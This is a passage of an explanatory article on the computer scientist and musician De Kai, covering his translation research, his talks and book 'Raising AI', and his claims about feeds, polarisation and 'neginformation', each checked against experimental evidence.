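# De Kai's public talks and interviews on AI, culture and "Raising AI"

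## Who is De Kai, and where has he made his case?

De Kai is a musician and a professor of computer science at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST). He goes by his given name professionally, though his research papers use his full name, Dekai Wu. From the early 1990s he worked on machine translation, mainly between Chinese and English. More recently he has turned to how artificial intelligence (AI) affects societies. MIT Press published his book *Raising AI: An Essential Guide to Parenting Our Future* in June 2025 (Chirag Shah's 2026 book, also called *Raising AI*, is a different work). Its central idea, which also appears in most of his recent talks, is that AI systems resemble children, who learn by imitating the people around them.

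### Career

De Kai earned his doctorate at Berkeley and did postdoctoral work in Toronto before joining HKUST in 1992, according to HKUST's faculty profile *Dekai WU*. He is also a Distinguished Research Scholar at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley. As a student he helped build the Unix Consultant, a program that used handwritten rules to answer plain-English questions about the Unix operating system. He told the Secure Talk Podcast in 2025 that within a week of joining the team he saw that handwritten rules would never scale, because people do nearly all their thinking by fast intuition rather than logic. His thesis, he says, was one of the first to argue for machine learning instead.

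Hong Kong had good material for it. The Legislative Council's transcripts exist in both Chinese and English, and a computer with no knowledge of either language can compare the two versions passage by passage. If "government building" keeps appearing opposite the same Chinese phrase, the two probably mean the same thing. *Linguist Teaches Machines the Mysteries of Language*, a newspaper profile (Wang, 2012), put the accuracy of the resulting translations at 86 to 96 per cent, which overstates the system's performance. The range comes from a 1995 paper by De Kai and Xuanyin Xia, whose abstract is on De Kai's university home page, *De Kai*. It measures the precision of entries in a dictionary of about 6,500 English words that the computer had compiled, not the accuracy of translated sentences, and reaching the upper end required people to filter the entries by hand.

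His main theoretical contribution, also from 1995, is inversion transduction grammar. An ordinary grammar describes how the sentences of one language divide into phrases; a transduction grammar generates a sentence and its translation together. In De Kai's version a phrase splits into two parts, and the parts stand either in the same order in both languages or in opposite orders:

A → [B C] (same order)

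A → ⟨B C⟩ (opposite order)

English "the book on the table" becomes something like "table-on book" in Chinese, so the second rule applies. These two rules, used at every level of the sentence, allow 22 of the 24 possible orders of four words, and a shrinking share as sentences get longer. This restriction lets a computer find the best translation in time that grows only polynomially with sentence length, whereas earlier statistical systems relied on slow searches.

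The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society, made De Kai one of its 17 founding fellows in 2011 for "significant contributions to machine translation and the development of inversion-transduction grammar".

De Kai later took on policy roles. He is an independent director of The Future Society, an AI policy think tank, and in 2019 Google named him one of eight members of its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to advise the company on AI ethics. Google announced the council in late March 2019 and cancelled it in early April, after employees protested against another member, Kay Coles James, then president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Most biographies of De Kai list the appointment without mentioning the cancellation, though the South China Morning Post's *AI scientist De Kai offers a new vision for 'parenting' AI*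 (2025) calls the council "short-lived". He taught his first HKUST course on AI ethics in the spring of 2020 and has taught the subject in most years since.

### The translation credit

Nearly every introduction to De Kai mentions his work on web translation, and the claim has grown over the years. According to Wang's profile, he launched an engine called Silc in 1995, which handled the first web translations from English to Chinese. TEDxBeijing, announcing a talk some years later, billed him as creator of the world's first web translator. In *How Partial Truths Are A Threat To Democracy* (2025), a talk in Klagenfurt, Austria, De Kai said that he had built the first "global-scale" online translators and that these "spawned the likes of Google Translate", as well as Microsoft's and Yahoo's. Startup Scene ME's *How Can We Make AI Conscious?* went further, calling him the engineer behind Google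 Translate and Siri, and Secure Talk wrote that he helped build both.

The Siri credit is less well supported. In announcing the ACL award, HKUST linked the Unix Consultant to later assistants such as Siri. De Kai claims only to have been in the group that built one of Siri's "great granddaddies", and he was the last of six authors on the project's 1988 journal paper.

Gaspari and Hutchins (2007) give an independent history of online translation in *Online and Free! Ten Years of Online Machine Translation*. They begin with the company Systran, which in 1988 offered translation to subscribers of Minitel, France's pre-web network. The American online service CompuServe offered its members machine translation in the mid-1990s. Systran started translating web pages on its own site in 1996, and on 9 December 1997 it launched Babel Fish with the search engine AltaVista. Gaspari and Hutchins call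 Babel Fish the first free online translation service. It translated between English and five other European languages, and by May 1998 it was handling 500,000 requests a day. They mention neither De Kai nor Silc.

De Kai therefore did not build the first online translator of any kind. But if Silc launched in 1995, it came a year before Systran's web service, and his modest 2012 claim is quite plausible because Babel Fish began without Chinese. The claim rests on his own account and on profiles that seem to draw on it. He offers no usage figures to support "global-scale", though such figures exist for Babel Fish.

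The word "spawned" is harder to defend. Yahoo's translator was Babel Fish under a new owner, and Yahoo paid Systran for the software. Google also licensed Systran's software at first, then from 2006 introduced a statistical system that Franz Och's team had built in-house. De Kai's work was also statistical, but an IBM group had published the first article on statistical translation earlier, in 1988. Robert Mercer, a member of that group, became a founding fellow of the ACL alongside De Kai. CogX's speaker profile *De Kai* is worded more carefully, crediting him with contributions to the "machine learning foundations of systems like" these translators.

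The basis of machine translation has also changed. When the ACL honoured him, HKUST described inversion transduction grammar as the mathematical basis of most leading translation systems. Google moved to neural networks in 2016, and in a 2019 paper De Kai's own group contrasted its grammar-based method with the usual neural design. None of this weakens his later argument much. He speaks as a builder who regrets how companies have used techniques he helped develop, and he needs only a modest claim to credit to do that.

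### Talks and interviews

The talks use a few technical terms. Training data are the examples from which a machine-learning system learns its behaviour. A recommendation algorithm chooses which posts, videos or results a person sees, usually by predicting what will hold their attention. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce language.

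De Kai likes to compare the amount of language a model needs with the amount a child needs. Justin Beals, the host of Secure Talk, told him that his book says a child has heard 15 million words by the age of four, while a model needs the square of that number, which is 225 trillion, or 15 million times as many. De Kai replied that he meant only to give an order of magnitude, but the figure looks too high even for that. Meta trained Llama 3, a large model released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is still roughly a million times the number of words the child has heard.

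One of his earlier TEDx talks, at TEDxBeijing, was on "Getting computers to understand music", not social harm. The announcement has no year, but it says another speaker had spent four years answering questions on Zhihu, a Chinese site that opened in 2011, so the event took place in 2015 or later.

De Kai next used the phrase "artificial children", well before the book came out. In his opening talk at the Vested Summit in the Egyptian resort of El Gouna, he said that AI at the time was nowhere near what a three-year-old can do, and he spoke of developing it as parents bring up a child. Startup Scene ME's page is dated 4 November 2025, but that seems to be the website's running date rather than the article's. The reporter treats the phrase as new and mentions neither the book nor the Google council among De Kai's credentials, which suggests the late 2010s. At the time, he was largely interested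 in how engineers might make machines more aware of context and how people could create things jointly with them.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, also had him debate the distant future on stage with three others in Puerto Rico, in the year before Covid as he recalls. They debated whether AIs would kill humanity, keep people as something like pets, take them in as uploaded minds or merge with them. De Kai argued for merging, and in 2025 he still thought it the natural course.

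By 2020 he was talking about a more immediate danger. On Technically Human, a podcast about ethics and technology, he and the host discussed whether AI that had absorbed human biases could drive extremism to the point where civilisation collapses. They also discussed his computer simulations of mask-wearing against Covid, which Barack Obama had shared online. He later gave a TEDx talk in San Miguel de Allende, Mexico, with the tagline "The biggest fear with AI is fear itself". TEDxSanMigueldeAllende's speaker page, *De Kai*, lists him as the author of a forthcoming book called *Artificial Children*, a working title that became the central image of *Raising AI*.

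Most of his remaining appearances were tied to the book's publication. In Klagenfurt he argued that partial truths that omit crucial context threaten democracy more than lies do, and he called the careless spreading of them "neginformation". He explained the parenting idea most fully to Beals, saying that AIs are neither gods nor slaves. In El Gouna he had compared AIs to three-year-olds, but he now described them as "feral" tweens. He told the South China Morning Post that he rejected the idea of an AI race between the United States and China and preferred to speak of an "AI climate change challenge", meaning a change in the social climate in which everyone lives. powerHouse's *Book Launch* (2025) announced a launch at its bookshop on 5 June, and 5x15's *De Kai* listed him with the novelists Robert Harris and Kaliane Bradley for an evening of short talks in London.

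Podcasts have focused on different parts of De Kai's argument. AI and You concentrated on collective responsibility. The main point of Team Human's *De Kai*, an interview with the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, was that how people behave in front of AIs matters more than what they tell them. *Are we Teaching AI the Wrong Things?*, from The Developing Life Podcast, presented AI as a reflection of its users. His other appearances include the Dov Baron Show and the Artificiality Institute.

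His best-documented lecture was at Georgetown University in Washington. The Center for Digital Ethics' *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer De Kai speaks at Georgetown* (2025) dates it to 15 October 2025. Georgetown University's *AI Pioneer De Kai Urges Humans to 'Parent' Artificial Intelligence Responsibly* quotes him as telling the audience, "We are the training data." He said that regulation and technical guardrails do not change the fact that ordinary people are the role models. He also said that this is the last generation of humans that will get to parent AIs, because other AIs in the laboratories will bring up the ones that follow. His talk in El Gouna had been about what engineers should build, whereas this one was about how the public should behave.

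| Date | Appearance | Audience | Form of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 or later | TEDxBeijing | Sold-out theatre, with interpreters for Chinese and English | Announcement |
| Probably late 2010s | Vested Summit, El Gouna | Entrepreneurs and engineers | Press report with quotations |
| 2020 | Technically Human | Listeners interested in technology ethics | Podcast episode with summary |
| Between 2020 and 2025 | TEDxSanMigueldeAllende | General public | Speaker page |
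| 2025 | TEDxKlagenfurt | General public | Video and full transcript |
| June 2025, or just before | Secure Talk Podcast | Security and compliance professionals | Full transcript |
| June 2025 | South China Morning Post | Newspaper readers | Article with quotations |
| 5 June 2025 | powerHouse | Bookshop audience | Announcement |
| June 2025 | 5x15, London | Audience for short talks by authors | Announcement |
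| 15 October 2025 | Georgetown University | More than 200 staff, students and visitors | University report with quotations |
| 2025 or later | AI and You | Listeners interested in AI | Podcast episode with summary |
| 2025 or later | Team Human | Rushkoff's listeners | Podcast episode with summary |
| 2025 or later | The Developing Life Podcast | Creative workers and entrepreneurs | Podcast episode with summary |

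De Kai also gives paid talks. Harry Walker Agency's *De Kai* lists the World Economic Forum, Chatham House and Allianz Global Investors among his past hosts. The agency offers talks including "Algorithmic Censorship", about what algorithms keep people from seeing, and "Why We Need Artificial Mindfulness", about the conflicting opinions on new AI technologies and how AI could become more effective and safer.

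### The book and the institute

Trade reviewers liked *Raising AI*. The Kirkus Reviews critic found it "clear and engaging" and its advice detailed, but noted that De Kai does not dwell on the economics of AI companies. Foreword Reviews called it "a compelling treatise", and the journal Science also reviewed it. A more critical reviewer, in *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, accepted the parenting metaphor but thought De Kai had chosen the wrong people as parents. The same reviewer still repeated the claim that De Kai's translation system gave rise to Google Translate.

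Later biographies describe the book as "award winning", but De Kai's *An Excerpt from Raising AI* lists only a place on the longlist for the 2025 Porchlight Business Book Awards. The Bookseller's *Raising AI* gives the paperback's publication date as 2 June 2026; an earlier biography, Videotage's *De Kai*, gave it as March.

That biography and a later one from Speakers Connect say that De Kai recently founded an Empathetic AI Institute. Neither names a colleague, project or publication, so the institute's work remains unknown.

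## Why does he say AI divides people, and what could translation and music do about it?

De Kai says AI divides people because the algorithms that choose their posts, videos and search results hide other groups' views, and people come to fear and then hate those they do not understand. He usually starts with his own career. In Strike Graph's *The AI Creator's Confession* (2025), the transcript of his Secure Talk interview, he says that when he arrived in Hong Kong in the early 1990s, a small English-speaking minority could barely communicate with the Chinese-speaking public. He hoped translation software would help them understand each other and prevent the kind of hostility that leads to war. He was concerned about war because his father was a theoretical physicist and he had grown up around Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, worrying about nuclear weapons.

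Around 2015 he realised that companies were using the same kinds of machine learning in news feeds, search engines and recommendation algorithms, with the opposite effect. He calls this his "Oppenheimer moment", after the physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. The comparison overstates his responsibility, since Oppenheimer worked on the bomb itself, while De Kai built translators and other people built the feeds. He more or less concedes this when he says the problem is how companies deploy the techniques. He gives no evidence on whether his translation software brought Hong Kong's two groups closer.

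The two uses differ mainly in what engineers train the software to do. They train a translation system to match what human translators wrote, and they typically train a feed to predict what a user will click, share or reply to. A post that insults a rival group may get many replies.

### From hidden views to dehumanisation

De Kai set out his causal chain most briefly at Georgetown:

1. Algorithms decide what people see and, more importantly in his view, what they do not see.
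2. People therefore know less about other groups, and they fear what they do not know.
3. Fear slides into anger and hatred.
4. Anger and hatred slide into demonisation, in which people regard the other group as evil, and then into dehumanisation, in which they stop regarding its members as fully human.

He calls the first step "algorithmic censorship". His speakers' agency, describing his talk of that name, says algorithms pick a few hundred things for a person to see and leave out billions. Censorship normally means that someone suppresses material on purpose, but De Kai's usage also covers a post that ranks too low for anyone to reach. By that definition every feed would count as censorship, even one that shows the newest posts first, because nobody can read billions of posts. The term does not help much with the more important question of which posts a feed leaves out.

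His talk in San Miguel de Allende was about how AI amplifies fear into a threat to humanity's existence, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *The biggest fear with AI is fear itself*. The chapter list in Class Central's *The Biggest Fear with AI Is Fear Itself* starts with "Fear is natural" and ends with two remedies, "Reducing resource scarcity" and "Increasing empathy".

In *Fear and AI*, an excerpt from his book, De Kai argues that humanity may destroy itself before AI can destroy us, because AI spreads fear while also putting cheap armed drones, and soon biological weapons, within reach of small groups. He thinks someone will eventually use these weapons out of fear.

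The excerpt offers little support for its psychological claims. De Kai writes that fear is our strongest emotion and that it drives anger and hatred, but the source he cites is a 2007 University of Bath news item about what motivates people to get fit. His main example is the collapse of Google's ethics council, where he says fear dominated the conversation on all sides and social media amplified it exponentially. But by his own account, the employees were protesting a council member's recent tweet about transgender people. They objected to a view they had seen, so the case is a poor example of people fearing what an algorithm has hidden.

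### What experiments on feeds have found

Several experiments are relevant to the chain, and most of them measure affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other.

Meta let academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election, and the first results came out in 2023. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, came closest to testing whether hidden views matter. In an experiment with 23,377 users, they cut what people saw from like-minded sources by about a third. Users then saw more from sources on the other side and less uncivil language. Their attitudes did not measurably change on any of eight measures, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

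For three months, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first instead of the usual ranking. They found no significant effect on affective polarisation or on how much users knew about politics. Bagchi and colleagues later pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so the usual ranking may have shown less misinformation than normal.

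The clearest evidence in De Kai's favour is more recent. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to experiment on X, formerly Twitter, without the company's help. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed. A language model picked out posts expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence, and the extension moved those posts up or down before participants saw them. The experiment involved 1,256 people and ran for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. The final version of the paper appeared in *Science* in 2025.

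According to Northeastern University, people who saw fewer hostile posts warmed to the opposing party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more cooled by about the same amount. Piccardi and colleagues compare that shift to roughly three years of change in the United States. The extension removed no posts. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told the university that they wanted to avoid concerns about censorship, though moving a post far enough down would count as censorship in De Kai's sense.

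Ranking for engagement can have a similar effect. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared how Twitter users responded to posts chosen by the platform's algorithm and to the newest posts from the accounts they followed. The algorithm's choices left users feeling better about their own political side and worse about the other.

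In both of these studies the harm came from hostile posts that people saw. De Kai puts more weight on what people don't see, and there the evidence is weaker. Bail and colleagues (2018) paid Republicans and Democrats to spend a month following a Twitter account that reposted messages from the other side's politicians and commentators. The Republicans became more conservative, and the Democrats did not change significantly. Metzler and Garcia cite a Twitter experiment with this result in their review, *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*. They also suggest that online echo chambers matter less than people assume and are smaller than offline ones.

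It is also unclear whether social media leaves people ignorant. The experiment in *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* suggests the opposite. Allcott and colleagues (2020) had already paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left knew less about the news, but their political views became less polarised. Knowing the news is different from knowing how another group thinks, but these findings still pose a problem for an argument that starts from ignorance.

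One experiment supports De Kai's link between unfamiliarity and hostility. Asimovic and colleagues (2021) paid people in Bosnia and Herzegovina to leave Facebook for a week around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide. Their regard for other ethnic groups fell, especially where nearly all their neighbours belonged to their own group. Facebook seems to have been one of their few points of contact with other groups, which is the opposite of what De Kai says feeds do.

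The experiments therefore support a shorter causal chain than his, in which feeds can show people hostile posts and those posts make them colder towards the other side. They do not test whether fear comes first, or show whether people who become 2 points colder would eventually come to dehumanise the other side.

They also cannot rule out a slower effect on society as a whole. Milli and colleagues point out that ranking may change what people choose to post, which an experiment that alters some users' feeds for a few months would miss. De Kai's comparison with climate change, made to the South China Morning Post, fits here because a climate can change for everyone at once. If he is right, comparing users within the same society will understate the harm. Testing that would require comparing whole communities over years, which is much harder to do.

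### The translation mindset

De Kai wants AI to help people move quickly between different groups' ways of seeing an issue. He calls this the translation mindset and usually explains it with the parable of the blind men and the elephant. One man feels a leg and says an elephant is like a tree. Another feels an ear and compares it to a palm, and a third feels the trunk and thinks of a snake. Each is partly right, and someone who could move between the three descriptions would understand the animal better than any of the men. Busy people rarely have time to do this for every issue, so De Kai thinks AI could help them, as Google Maps helps him with directions.

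The idea grew out of his technical work. In dotmagazine's *Teaching AI to Learn* (2019), he said that linguists had gone wrong by studying one language at a time. He argued that children learn a language by matching what they hear with what they see and feel, so even learning a first language involves a kind of translation. He concluded that the true universals lie in the relationships between languages. He now says his research programme is moving from language translation to "cultural translation", which means helping people understand how other groups frame things.

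De Kai calls the result empathy, by which he means conscious cognitive empathy, the deliberate effort to see a matter as someone from a different group sees it. He distinguishes this from sympathy, which is reacting to another person's feelings from one's own point of view, for example with pity, and from affective empathy, the reflex that makes someone wince when a stranger trips. Conscious cognitive empathy takes mental work, and he says that people struggling to feed their families can rarely manage it, so he wants AI to help. The AI only has to describe the other group's framing well enough for a person to understand it, and it does not need feelings of its own to do that.

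One of De Kai's examples is the "war on drugs". He says that once people think of drug policy as a war, they want to win it, and they do not ask who the enemy is or how it could ever surrender. Suppose two neighbours disagree. One says the city is losing the war on drugs and needs more arrests, and the other says that addiction is an illness. An AI with a translation mindset might tell the second neighbour that the first wants his children to walk to school without passing dealers, and believes that arrests keep dealers away. It might tell the first that the second wants fewer people to die, and believes that fear of arrest stops drug users from calling an ambulance. Both could be right. They would then be arguing about the same thing, though they would still have to find out what arrests do in their city and decide which harm matters more.

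The parable makes this look easier than it is, because all three men are right about the part they touch. If one of them denied that elephants have trunks, an assistant that presented his view as another partial truth would mislead the other two. De Kai said on the Artificiality Institute's podcast that he prefers helping people understand different cultural framings to enforcing a single universal truth. That works well for questions of value and emphasis, but on questions of fact the assistant also has to say when someone is wrong.

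### Can AI translate a point of view?

Success at translating words does not show that AI can translate between opposing outlooks. De Kai's early system learned from Hong Kong's bilingual legislative transcripts. Two sides of a political dispute leave no such record, because they usually do not mean the same thing. A bilingual reader can also check a translation, but few people know two opposing outlooks from the inside. One possible test is whether people who hold a view accept the AI's account of it as their own.

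Language models can at least write such accounts, since they have learned from text by people on many sides. An opinion piece from Knowledge at Wharton goes further and calls AI a "mindset translator" for business groups that start from different assumptions, but two experiments give better evidence.

Argyle and colleagues (2023) paired Americans who disagreed about gun control for online chats. In some chats, a language model suggested more understanding ways for one person to phrase a message before sending it. The other person in those chats rated the conversation more highly and became more willing to respect opposing views. Participants' positions on guns changed little, but De Kai wants people to understand each other and does not expect them to agree on everything.

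Tessler and colleagues (2024), working mainly at Google DeepMind, built a system that mediates within small groups. Each member wrote an opinion on a question of British politics. The system drafted a statement meant to win the whole group's support, then revised it in response to the members' criticisms. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. This is a success, though a shared statement can win support by leaving out whatever people most disagree about.

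In both studies, researchers arranged the setting and participants had agreed to take part. Neither shows that people would choose such a tool over a feed that entertains them, or that a company would profit from offering one. A system that can reframe an issue can also manipulate people. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. De Kai's remedy is technically plausible, but like a feed, it depends heavily on who runs the system and what they train it to do.

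### Music as a meeting point

De Kai's music is an older attempt at the same thing. He formed the band ReOrientate in Hong Kong in 2010, according to South China Morning Post's *Unconventional thinker sees the science in song*, and plays percussion and keyboards in it. Every track starts from flamenco and adds other musical traditions, using instruments such as the erhu, a two-stringed Chinese fiddle, and the guzheng, a Chinese zither. Asia Society's *A[ndalu]sia*, a concert announcement, gives the group's aim as "transcending communication barriers".

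In an interview reproduced on the booking site Sonicbids, De Kai describes music as conversation. Flamenco already has calls and responses, and ReOrientate passes them between traditions. Its song "Listen (To Each Other)" is a conversation in English, Chinese and Hindi. He says listeners of every background find a familiar "anchor point" in the songs, which helps them hear the unfamiliar parts. The blues is one such anchor point. Dropping the flattened fifth from the six-note blues scale leaves a Chinese pentatonic scale, so a listener who knows the blues already knows the notes.

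His account of flamenco's history is less well supported. He says the band is taking the music back to its "oldest roots in east Asia". Linguists trace the Romani language to India, but flamenco took shape in southern Spain, centuries after the Roma arrived there.

The anchor point is also useful for translating perspectives, because people may listen more readily to an opposing view that begins with something they already accept. But De Kai also says that different people hear the same song differently. That does no harm in music, but neighbours arguing about drug policy eventually need to settle on one policy. His evidence is also limited to what he has noticed in audiences who chose to come, and he does not claim that they left with warmer feelings about other groups.

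Music also shapes his view of AI as a creative tool. He told Strike Graph's podcast that musicians once objected to the piano as too mechanical and that percussionists objected to drum machines in the 1980s. Both instruments allowed lazy work, but creative people found new uses for them. He has turned flamenco rhythms with shifting metres into breakbeats, the chopped-up drum patterns of hip-hop and dance music. Software also does the work of a recording crew that he could not afford to hire for every track. He is less impressed by asking a machine to "write me my next track in my style", which he sarcastically called a very creative prompt.

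He takes this further in a talk called "Artificial Creativity". Its description says generative tools "fool users into thinking they've become truly creative" and promises better criteria for judging them, but doesn't list any. *Original Creativity, Associative Creativity, and AI*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, offers one possible criterion. Associative creativity combines familiar things in unexpected ways, and the article says generative AI excels at it. Original creativity requires something more, since nobody would credit a cat with a poem it happened to type by walking across a keyboard.

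By this standard the tools are creative in one sense, so "fool" is too strong. Much of ReOrientate's work also combines familiar things. If its songs are more creative than a generated track, the difference must be in why the musicians chose those combinations, which a listener cannot always hear. In the 2025 interview De Kai also said that AI was still performing "parlor tricks" much of the time, but he expected that to change very fast.

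## Why does he say missing context is worse than lies, and how would mindfulness help?

De Kai says that leaving out crucial context misleads people more than lying does, because partial truths are easier to believe and far more common. He made this argument most fully in his Klagenfurt talk. His remedy is mindfulness, meaning that people, and eventually AI systems, should notice and question their automatic reactions.

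De Kai began the talk by asking the audience to imagine a video in their feed. A dozen people are beating and kicking a couple of others, and most viewers side with the victims. He then described the 20 seconds before the clip, in which the people being beaten had fired guns at an unarmed crowd trying to hide. The short clip is genuine, so checking whether the beating happened would not reveal the missing context.

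### Four kinds of misleading information

De Kai starts from a classification by Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan, whose 2017 report for the Council of Europe made the term "information disorder" popular. They describe three types. Misinformation is false but shared without meaning harm, disinformation is false and shared in order to harm, and malinformation is genuine but shared in order to harm. De Kai objects that falsehood and malice are independent of each other, so there should be four combinations:

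| | Spread maliciously | Spread carelessly |
|---|---|---|
| **Outright falsehood** | Disinformation | Misinformation |
| **Partial truth without crucial context** | Malinformation | Neginformation |

De Kai's typical spreader of neginformation is "Uncle Mike", who keeps sharing misleading posts because he never checks the context. Fact-checking and looking for bad actors do not stop him, because what he shares is true and he means no harm.

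De Kai says neginformation is the most common kind, because partial truths outnumber falsehoods and Uncle Mikes outnumber propagandists. He also says it is the most misleading kind, because lies often sound extreme or contradict what people already know, while a partial truth lets people fill the gaps with their own biases. He concludes that it is the real existential threat to democratic decision-making. He gives no counts for the first claim and no experiment for the second.

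De Kai's grid is tidier than the classification it corrects. *Raising AI, Chapter 12* (2025), an extract from his book, accurately gives Wardle and Derakhshan's definition of malinformation, including their point that it often involves making private information public. In the talk, he replaced this with partial truths that omit crucial context. The change matters because one of their examples is revenge porn, which can do great harm without misleading anyone and so does not fit in a grid of misleading information. His version has some basis, though, because their diagram, as shown in the chapter, also lists deliberately changing the context or date of genuine material.

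De Kai says neginformation had no name before his book and talks. The word is his, but others had already noticed the problem. Wardle and Derakhshan's report listed "misleading content" under misinformation. The American fact-checking site PolitiFact rates statements that leave out important details "Half True", and Facebook's fact-checkers have had a "missing context" label since 2020. Simion and Kelp (2026), in *On Conceptual Disinformation*, agree with De Kai that subtly misleading content fools people more easily than blunt falsehoods. But they see no need for a fourth category, because they argue that disinformation doesn't have to be false or intended to mislead.

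De Kai blames the oversight on experts' own biases. He says everyone repeats the three types because people find groups of three persuasive. In his view, experts also look for bad actors because they distrust ideas from adversaries, and look for lies because they judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions. There are simpler explanations. The three types are the three regions in Wardle and Derakhshan's diagram of two overlapping circles, one for falsehood and one for intent to harm. People also have good reasons to care who is speaking, because a propaganda network will try again and a reader who cannot check a claim has to rely partly on the speaker's record.

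### Who decides which context is crucial?

Every statement leaves something out. Suppose a third clip, from a minute earlier, showed the crowd setting fire to the couple's house. Viewers might change their minds again, and an even earlier clip could change them back. One reasonable test is to call an omission crucial if learning what was left out would change most people's conclusion. The omission in the original video meets this test, because hardly anyone who saw the shooting would still see the couple as innocent victims.

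Missing context is harder to judge in politics. According to openparliament.ca, a questioner at a Canadian parliamentary committee asked how to classify a party's narrative that intentionally omits parts of a matter. Nearly every party's narrative would qualify, and each party would say that its opponents had left out the crucial part. If a platform ranked posts by how complete they were, someone there would have to settle these disputes and would gain power over what people see, which De Kai criticises as algorithmic censorship.

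De Kai's own book, *Raising AI*, says that the heads of big technology companies, including Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos, "have actually begged for regulation". *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, a review on the forum LessWrong, calls this claim a perfect example of neginformation. The review points out that the book cites no source, that Bezos had offered to help the Trump administration cut federal rules, and that Zuckerberg had signed a letter asking Europe for data rules that would make it easier for Meta to train AI.

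The charge is largely fair, since the book omits that these companies also lobby against rules they dislike. But the review leaves out context too. Zuckerberg called for new internet rules in the Washington Post in 2019, and later that year Bezos said Amazon was drafting regulations for facial recognition. "Begged" is too strong for either man, but both had asked for some regulation.

X's Community Notes are one partial answer to the question of who decides. Users write notes that add context to a post, and X publishes a note only if people who have usually disagreed in their past ratings find it helpful. This suits De Kai's aims well, because the context comes from ordinary users and has to make sense to more than one side. But the most divisive posts may never get a note, because the two sides can't agree on one.

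### How much harm do misleading truths do?

The best evidence for De Kai's claim about scale comes from Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand, who published a study of Covid vaccine stories in *Science* in 2024. They reasoned that a story's harm depends on how persuasive it is and how many people see it. As MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes, they showed thousands of people headlines from 130 stories and measured how each headline changed people's willingness to get vaccinated. They used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 links popular on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, then combined each prediction with the number of people who had viewed the link.

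Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received 8.7 million views, or 0.3 per cent of the total. A single Chicago Tribune story, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination, received 54.9 million. The headline was accurate, and the article said the cause of death was uncertain, but most people on social media never click through. The headline also omitted how many vaccinated people had come to no harm.

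CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* estimates that unflagged stories casting doubt on the vaccine lowered the average user's intention to get vaccinated by a total of 2.28 percentage points, 46 times the 0.05-point drop from flagged stories.

This supports De Kai's point about scale but contradicts his point about persuasion. Flagged stories did more damage per view, but the unflagged partial truths did more harm in total because far more people saw them. His claim that missing context is "even more misleading than outright lies" therefore fails in the one case where researchers have measured both on a large scale.

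The study is limited evidence for his grid. It compares flagged stories with unflagged ones, and some of the unflagged ones may have been false stories that no fact-checker had examined. The effects are also predictions about what people intended to do, and they concern vaccines, so they are weak evidence about elections. Uncle Mike may have helped spread the Tribune story, but a professional newsroom wrote the headline. Rand accordingly advised editors to ask whether a headline is likely to leave readers with a false impression.

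De Kai is right that researchers had neglected the problem. In Penn Today's *How unflagged, factual content drives vaccine hesitancy* (2024), Watts says thousands of papers since 2016 have studied false information online, but almost none have studied information that is merely biased.

### Does he describe human biases accurately?

De Kai says that algorithms exploit missing context by predicting how people's biases will fill the gaps. If viewers like the couple in the video, they look harder for a reason why the couple fired. They may also feel more for two identifiable victims than for an anonymous crowd. He adds that the algorithms do this "unconsciously", a misleading description of a fairly simple process. Someone uploads a version of the video without the first 20 seconds, more people react to it than to the full version, and the recommendation algorithm learns to show it more often,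 without needing a model of human psychology.

Several of the biases on his list are well established, including confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what we already believe. The evidence for the backfire effect is much weaker. De Kai says that people who first see a misleading partial truth will react to contrary evidence "by digging in our heels even harder", and he told Strike Graph much the same. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler made the idea famous by reporting in 2010 that, after reading a correction, some conservatives believed more firmly that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction.

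Later researchers mostly failed to find the effect. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people, and none of the corrections backfired. Nyhan and Reifler then joined them for a study in which fact-checks of Donald Trump made his supporters' beliefs more accurate but hardly changed their opinion of him.

The evidence suggests that people update their beliefs when they see the missing context, but often by too little, which is another bias on De Kai's list. This helps his argument more than it hurts it, because if corrections usually backfired, supplying the missing 20 seconds would make matters worse.

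He also told the Klagenfurt audience that when people rate something "99% certain", they are wrong about 40 per cent of the time. He named no source, but Wikipedia's list of cognitive biases gives the same two figures and limits them to "certain types of questions", context that the talk omitted. The 40 per cent figure may come from a study by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, who asked people to estimate quantities such as the number of eggs produced in the United States in a year. Each person gave a range that they were 98 per cent sure contained the answer, and the answer fell outside the range about 43 per cent of the time.

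Guessing an obscure number is a poor test of how reliable people's certainty is in general. Pauline and Joe Adams (1960) asked people to spell difficult words, and those who said they were completely certain were wrong about 20 per cent of the time. People were overconfident in both experiments, but how overconfident they are depends heavily on the task.

### Mindfulness in people

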